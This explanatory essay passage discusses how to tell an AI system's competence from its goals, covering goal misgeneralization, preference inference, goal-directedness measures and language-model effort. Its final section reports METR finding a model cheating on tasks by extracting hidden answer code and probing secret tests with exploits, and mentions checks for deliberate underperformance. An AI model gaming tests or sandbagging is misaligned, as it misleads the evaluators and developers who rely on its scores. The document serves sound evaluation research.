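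One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training it could follow an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent got round every obstacle and followed the partner. It kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

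### Does quick tuning measure separability?

To say that the skill has carried over, we need a test of it that doesn't depend on the system using it for the intended goal. Under Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data.

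The CoinRun network appears to hold a goal that can be changed on its own. Armstrong and colleagues used a method called ACE to generate two guesses about what the rewards had been for, and a person chose the right one from two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training with the chosen guess as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The original training took 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many. ACE is a proprietary algorithm that the researchers were promoting. Even so, nobody could expect a network to learn to cross these levels from scratch in 100,000 steps.

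The Craftax result is harder to judge. Training for the new reward took 5% as long as the original training, but the original training covered the whole game. The test requires a comparison with a new network trained only to kill cows, which might not need a billion steps either.

The test can also give different answers depending on which goal the network was trained on first, so there is no single answer to whether the skill is separate from the two goals. In the experiment by Soemers and colleagues, earlier training on Hex helped a network learn misère Hex, but earlier training on misère Hex didn't help it learn Hex. By this standard, the Hex player was probably capable of misère Hex, but there is no sign that the misère player was capable of Hex.

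Passing the test shows that something useful carried over, but not what it was. The tuning might have changed a stored goal and left everything else alone. It might have strengthened one practised skill relative to others, as Bush suspects it did in Craftax. Or the network might have kept only general abilities, such as recognising objects, and quickly learned a new set of reactions. Only in the first case is the network's goal replaceable in the sense that a planner's is.

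We could separate these explanations by tuning a system in a few situations and testing it in others. Suppose we tune a delivery robot to go to room 3 using only trips that begin in the lobby. If the tuning changed a stored destination, the robot should also find room 3 from the far end of the corridor. It should succeed only from the lobby and places along the way if it learned a new route instead. Armstrong and colleagues' agent passed a mild version of this test. It collected coins in tens of thousands of levels, but they were all of the same general kind as its training levels.

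The work needed for further changes is also evidence of whether the goal is separate. With a destination cell, the hundredth change of goal takes as little work as the first. If every new goal in Craftax takes 50 million steps, then twenty goals take as much training as the original network did. That could still be worthwhile because it reduces relearning, but it doesn't exchange the goal on its own.

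### Prompts and fine-tuning in language models

Users routinely redirect language models by changing the prompt, which requires no training. This looks much more like overwriting a stored goal than anything in the game-playing networks. But a prompt can be ambiguous, just as a set of training levels can. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering.

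The prompt told Gopher to give an expression's value once all variables were known. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer after the user replied. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it also had the goal of asking at least one question. This suggests that a goal may be hard to specify even when it is easy to replace.

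*Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behaviour more lastingly. Shah and colleagues compare how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned on human preferences, responded to a question about stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Presumably GPT-3 had already learned most of the relevant facts from its training text, and fine-tuning made the model use them to answer. Shah and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learned to be informative whether or not an answer was harmful. They aren't sure this was unintended, because the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first.

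Researchers can also steer language models by adding a vector to their activations, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. A natural check for either kind of change is to run general benchmarks before and after it. If the scores stay the same, one might say that the change altered the goal but not the competence.

The scores support only part of that claim. Let M be the original model, M′ the changed model, a the goal of answering test questions correctly and g′ the new goal. Benchmarks compare

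$$J(M,a)\quad\text{with}\quad J(M',a)$$

while replaceability also requires J(M′, g′) to be high. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to steer its users towards one brand of printer, and its score on a science test doesn't change. The developer has learned that the fine-tuning did little damage to the model's ability to answer science questions. The model might be a skilful persuader that adapts its case to each customer, or it might just add the brand's name to every answer. To find out, one would have to measure how many customers it persuades, preferably against a model trained for sales from the start.

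Even for the old goal, a test can show that performance is unchanged only to within a margin of error. If a fine-tuned model answers 1,000 test questions, correcting 20 of its earlier mistakes but making 25 new ones, its score falls by half a percentage point. Allowing for chance in the choice of questions, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of about 0.8. The overall score also doesn't show that 45 answers changed, or that they might all concern one subject. A test made of short questions reveals little about whether the model can still carry out a project with hundreds of steps.

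A lower score is also ambiguous, because a model fine-tuned to refuse chemistry questions will do badly on a chemistry test even if it has forgotten nothing. The quick-tuning test is most useful here. If a little further training on questions from one part of chemistry restores the model's answers in the rest, the knowledge was probably still there, and the fine-tuning had changed only whether the model used it.

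## Can competence and goal be told apart by watching behaviour?

A developer who can retrain a chemistry model can find out whether it can no longer do chemistry or just doesn't do it. Most people can't retrain the systems they deal with or look inside them, so they have to infer both a system's competence and its goal from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can do this without assuming something about the competence or the goal.

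They had in mind machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and need not be any good at it. In the terms used here, R is the stored goal and p belongs to the mechanism. An observer sees only the policy π that results:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Behaviour fixes only the combination of planner and reward, and many combinations produce the same policy.

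### Three robots that turn left

A delivery robot always turns left at a junction where left leads towards room 1 and right leads towards room 3. At least three kinds of robot would do this.

| Robot | Stored reward for left | Stored reward for right | How it chooses | Its score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | 1 | 1 |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
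| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Always left | 0 | 0 |

The competent robot does as well as possible by the standard of its own goal, and the perverse robot does as badly as possible by the standard of its own. The habitual robot can't do badly, because its stored goal doesn't distinguish between the two rooms. Someone who has seen only left turns can't tell which robot this is, so they can't tell whether its performance J is the best or the worst possible.

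The same trick works for any behaviour. We can always describe a system as getting a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and as choosing the highest reward. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the system choose the lowest, we get a perverse version that behaves the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. So if we know nothing about the planner, the robot's left turns don't rule out any goal. Its goal might be to reach room 3, and it might be very bad at getting there.

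We could tell the three robots apart by overwriting their stored rewards. If we store 1 for left and 0 for right, and then swap the numbers, the competent robot turns left and then right, the perverse robot turns right and then left, and the habitual robot turns left both times. But this test changes the inside of the robot, like the edits to the maze network, and it requires knowing how the robot reads its memory. If the stored numbers were penalties instead of rewards, a competent robot would pick the lower number, just as the perverse robot does.

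Watching how the robot responds to orders isn't enough to separate its competence from its goal. If it always goes where people send it, its behaviour fits both a robot that is competently trying to obey and one that is trying to disobey but fails every time, though the second description is silly.

### More evidence and simpler explanations

Watching for longer doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and exactly how the environment works, so there is nothing left to observe.

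A more familiar problem is that the best route to room 1 may also be the best route to room 2, so we can't tell which room a robot is heading for by watching it in one building. If we know that the robot always takes the best route, we can solve this by watching it in other buildings. Without that knowledge, all the rival explanations also fit what the robot does in each new building.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. Suppose a helper knows that one turn is worth 1 to the robot and the other −1, but not which is which. A wrong guess scores 2 below the best result. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0, which is 1 below the best result whichever turn is better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier, more general theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

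The obvious reply is that perverse and habitual robots are far-fetched and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity) and argue as follows.

1. Take any pair of planner and reward that explains the behaviour, including the sensible one. A short extra program can apply the planner to the reward and so produce the policy.
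2. Another short program can turn the policy into a habitual system, by ignoring the reward and always following the policy.
3. A similar program can turn it into a system that gets 1 for each action in the policy and chooses the highest reward.
4. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one available.
5. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible pair into a perverse one, so those two are also about equally long.

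A list of habits for every situation may not be much longer than a description of a planner and a goal. The shortest way to write the list may be "do whatever this planner would do with this goal", which adds only a few words to that description.

The argument does not rule out some help from simplicity. Description lengths depend on the programming language, as they do in the measure of universal intelligence, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a language in which the conversions above are short. Even then, the proof shows only that the lengths are nearly equal, so for a robot that really has a planner and a destination cell, the sensible pair might be the simplest by a few bits.

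For people, Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the habitual one, because it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is. They cite a study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to state how much of each price came from liking the product and how much from the irrelevant number. That split can't be worked out from the prices alone, and it seems to differ between chocolate and wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, though they give reasons for it. If it's right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation.

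### Assumptions that narrow the choice

We can learn about a system's goal from its behaviour if we know its planner. For example, if we know that a robot always chooses the action with the highest reward and we see it turn left, its reward for turning left must be at least as high as its reward for turning right. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that allow such inferences *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, or which rewards are likely, and observation alone can't supply them.

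A popular one is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that a system makes mistakes at random but chooses better actions more often. For a choice between two turns worth u_L and u_R, it gives

$$\Pr(\text{left})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_L-u_R)\big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of test-takers, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If left is worth 1 more than right and β is 2, the robot turns left 88% of the time. Requiring β to be positive rules out the perverse robot. But how often the robot turns left depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a careless robot with a lot to gain can look exactly like a careful one with little to gain.

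Noisy rationality also fails when mistakes are systematic. A robot planning with an old map may take the same detour past room 2 on every trip. Random mistakes wouldn't repeat, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the robot values passing room 2. Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with a person's preferences, though this works only for the biases they thought to include.

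People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. That would explain why we find it absurd to describe the robot as perverse, even though the description is consistent with what we observe.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns noisy rationality into a measurement. For a single decision D with k options in a situation S, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π towards a utility function U is

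$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{k}\Big]$$

where π_β is the noisily rational policy for U, and β can also be negative. The formula compares how well the goal predicts the system's choices with how well blind guessing does. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. We can work out the scores of other mice in the same way:

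| Mouse | Score for the goal "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 |

The measure separates pursuing the cheese from a habit of going left only because the cheese moves. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always goes left would also score 0.69. The measure still gives pursuit and avoidance the same score, and making the score for avoidance negative would mean assuming that there is no mouse that wants the cheese but is terrible at getting it.

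The score also mixes effort with ability. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might always see it but not always try to reach it. Or it might always try, but rely on a sense of smell that is wrong one time in five. The same movements score 0.19 if we assume the mouse knows where the cheese is, but 0.69 if we assume it knows only what it smells, because it then always makes the best choice available to it.

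An experiment in the paper shows how easily an observer can choose too narrow a goal. An agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid, and the researchers widened the region from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier, much as Yudkowsky's bits do for larger targets. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

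The analyst also has to decide what a goal can be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, every system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness, because we can again suppose that it wants to do whatever it does. The paper therefore advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness using goals about the text it writes.

### Comparing a model's effort with its ability

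The mouse with a poor sense of smell suggests testing ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this for language models. They fix the goal by telling the model what to do, and define goal-directedness as how far the model uses its capabilities towards that goal:

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

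R_actual is the model's score, R_random is the score for acting at random, and R_able is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. The comparison is therefore with the model's own best score, whereas the earlier normalisation used the best score any mechanism could achieve.

In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. When there are five blocks to choose from, choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm and choosing perfectly gives 17.5 cm. Suppose two models both average 16.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm better than random. If the first measures well enough to reach 17 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. If the second couldn't do better than 16.5 cm, it scores 1. Equal performance can therefore come from a capable model that doesn't try hard or a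 less capable one that does.

To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
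| Plan and execute | Also build the towers | The same, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Also measure the blocks first | All the abilities above |

A single measurement of an 8 cm block has a standard error of 0.8 cm. Averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 cm, so a model whose goal is to build a tall tower should measure repeatedly. In the building tasks, one action in five goes wrong at random, and the model sometimes receives an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

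Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

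Ranking the models by goal-directedness gives a different order from ranking them by performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness was lower. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it. The order by goal-directedness was roughly the same across all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score measures a property of the model and not just of one task.

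Everitt and colleagues also tried changing the models' effort through prompts. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its measuring ability would have allowed.

These scores rely on the assumption that the model makes a full effort in the small tests. If the model in the earlier example had also been lazy when only estimating heights, its estimated ability might have been 16.5 cm instead of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness would then have come out as 1, and its lack of effort would have looked like a lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less goal-directedness, and point out that most models did better on the parts than on the whole. They also found that longer conversations alone couldn't explain the difference. But this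 evidence doesn't rule out some laziness in both settings.

A model may also have goals besides the one in its instructions. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be using its full ability to balance accuracy against length. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and say they measure only how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it was given. They therefore assume which goal to judge by and don't discover which goal the model has. Their results may also not carry over to newer systems, because the models they tested are now old and they left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

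### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so they object that the mouse would count as directed towards anything it can't influence. But maximum entropy goal-directedness gives every mouse a score of zero in that grid, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict which way the mouse will go. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available. That seems acceptable for a measure of evidence, since even if the mouse wants cheese, nothing it can do in that grid would reveal it.

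Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese it can eat immediately. It might even be looking for something yellow and have no notion of cheese. If all the cheese in the experiment is yellow, "cheese" and "yellow things" make the same predictions, so they get the same score. An experimenter could add white cheese and lemons, but there would always be further distinctions to test. The same difficulty arose with the CoinRun network, whose goal could have been the coin or the end of the level.

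Competence and goal are even harder to tell apart when agents watch each other. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second faces the same problem of attribution, since it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may move away because it expects the second to draw the wrong conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods for analysing such games quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

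They doubt that looking inside a system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a separate classifier couldn't predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is only weak evidence that goals can't be detected inside a network, because they tried just two kinds of classifier on raw weights and say that the choice of classifier might explain the failure. Researchers have had more success with activations, as in the maze network.

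Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. They seem right about what the score depends on, but it isn't arbitrary, because two people who agree on the possible goals, the mouse's information and the situations to test will calculate the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations. A simulation could show what a system does in many conditions, but it wouldn't divide that behaviour into skill and goal.

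### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

In 2026, testers had to choose which goal to judge a leading AI model by, and their choice changed its measured ability more than twentyfold. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures ability by a *50% time horizon*. It times skilled people on various software tasks, then has the model attempt them. It fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

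When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. The estimate of its time horizon depends on what one does with such attempts:

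| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is its standard method.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It passes three without cheating, fails three without cheating and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if we count cheating as failure, 50% if we discard the four attempts where it cheated, and 70% if we count cheating as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer, depending on how we count cheating, even though its behaviour is the same in each case.

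Let r be the goal of solving the task within the rules and s the goal of getting a passing mark by any means. Counting cheating as failure estimates the average of r(h) over the runs, and counting it as success estimates the average of s(h). Each average is a value of J only if the model holds the corresponding goal. If the model was pursuing s, the figure of 11.3 hours measures it by r, a goal it didn't hold. If it had tried to follow the rules, it might have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated.

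Estimating competence from only the attempts without cheating assumes that those attempts are representative. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval ran from less than two working days to more than five working years.

The choice can also affect how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting its cheating as success might put it ahead, though a fair comparison would have to count the other models' cheating in the same way. Someone hiring a programmer would want the ranking by r, but someone worried about a model breaking into other systems might care more about s, since finding a hidden test suite takes skill.

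METR relied on other evidence. It believed, based on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR could also read the model's written reasoning, which can help show whether a model misunderstood the rules or knowingly broke them. METR warns that prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. A change of wording could therefore shift the measured horizon even if the model's weights stay the same.

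A system may also score below its ability, so a score earned within the rules is at best a lower bound on that ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

METR has since added tasks that a program can't mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A human judge is harder to satisfy with a stolen answer key, but the cause of the failure is still uncertain. The models may lack the judgement to design a useful test, or they may have aimed for something that merely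 looked complete. Everitt and colleagues' approach suggests asking the same models to pick out the useful designs from a mixed set. If they can do that reliably but still submit useless designs, poor judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
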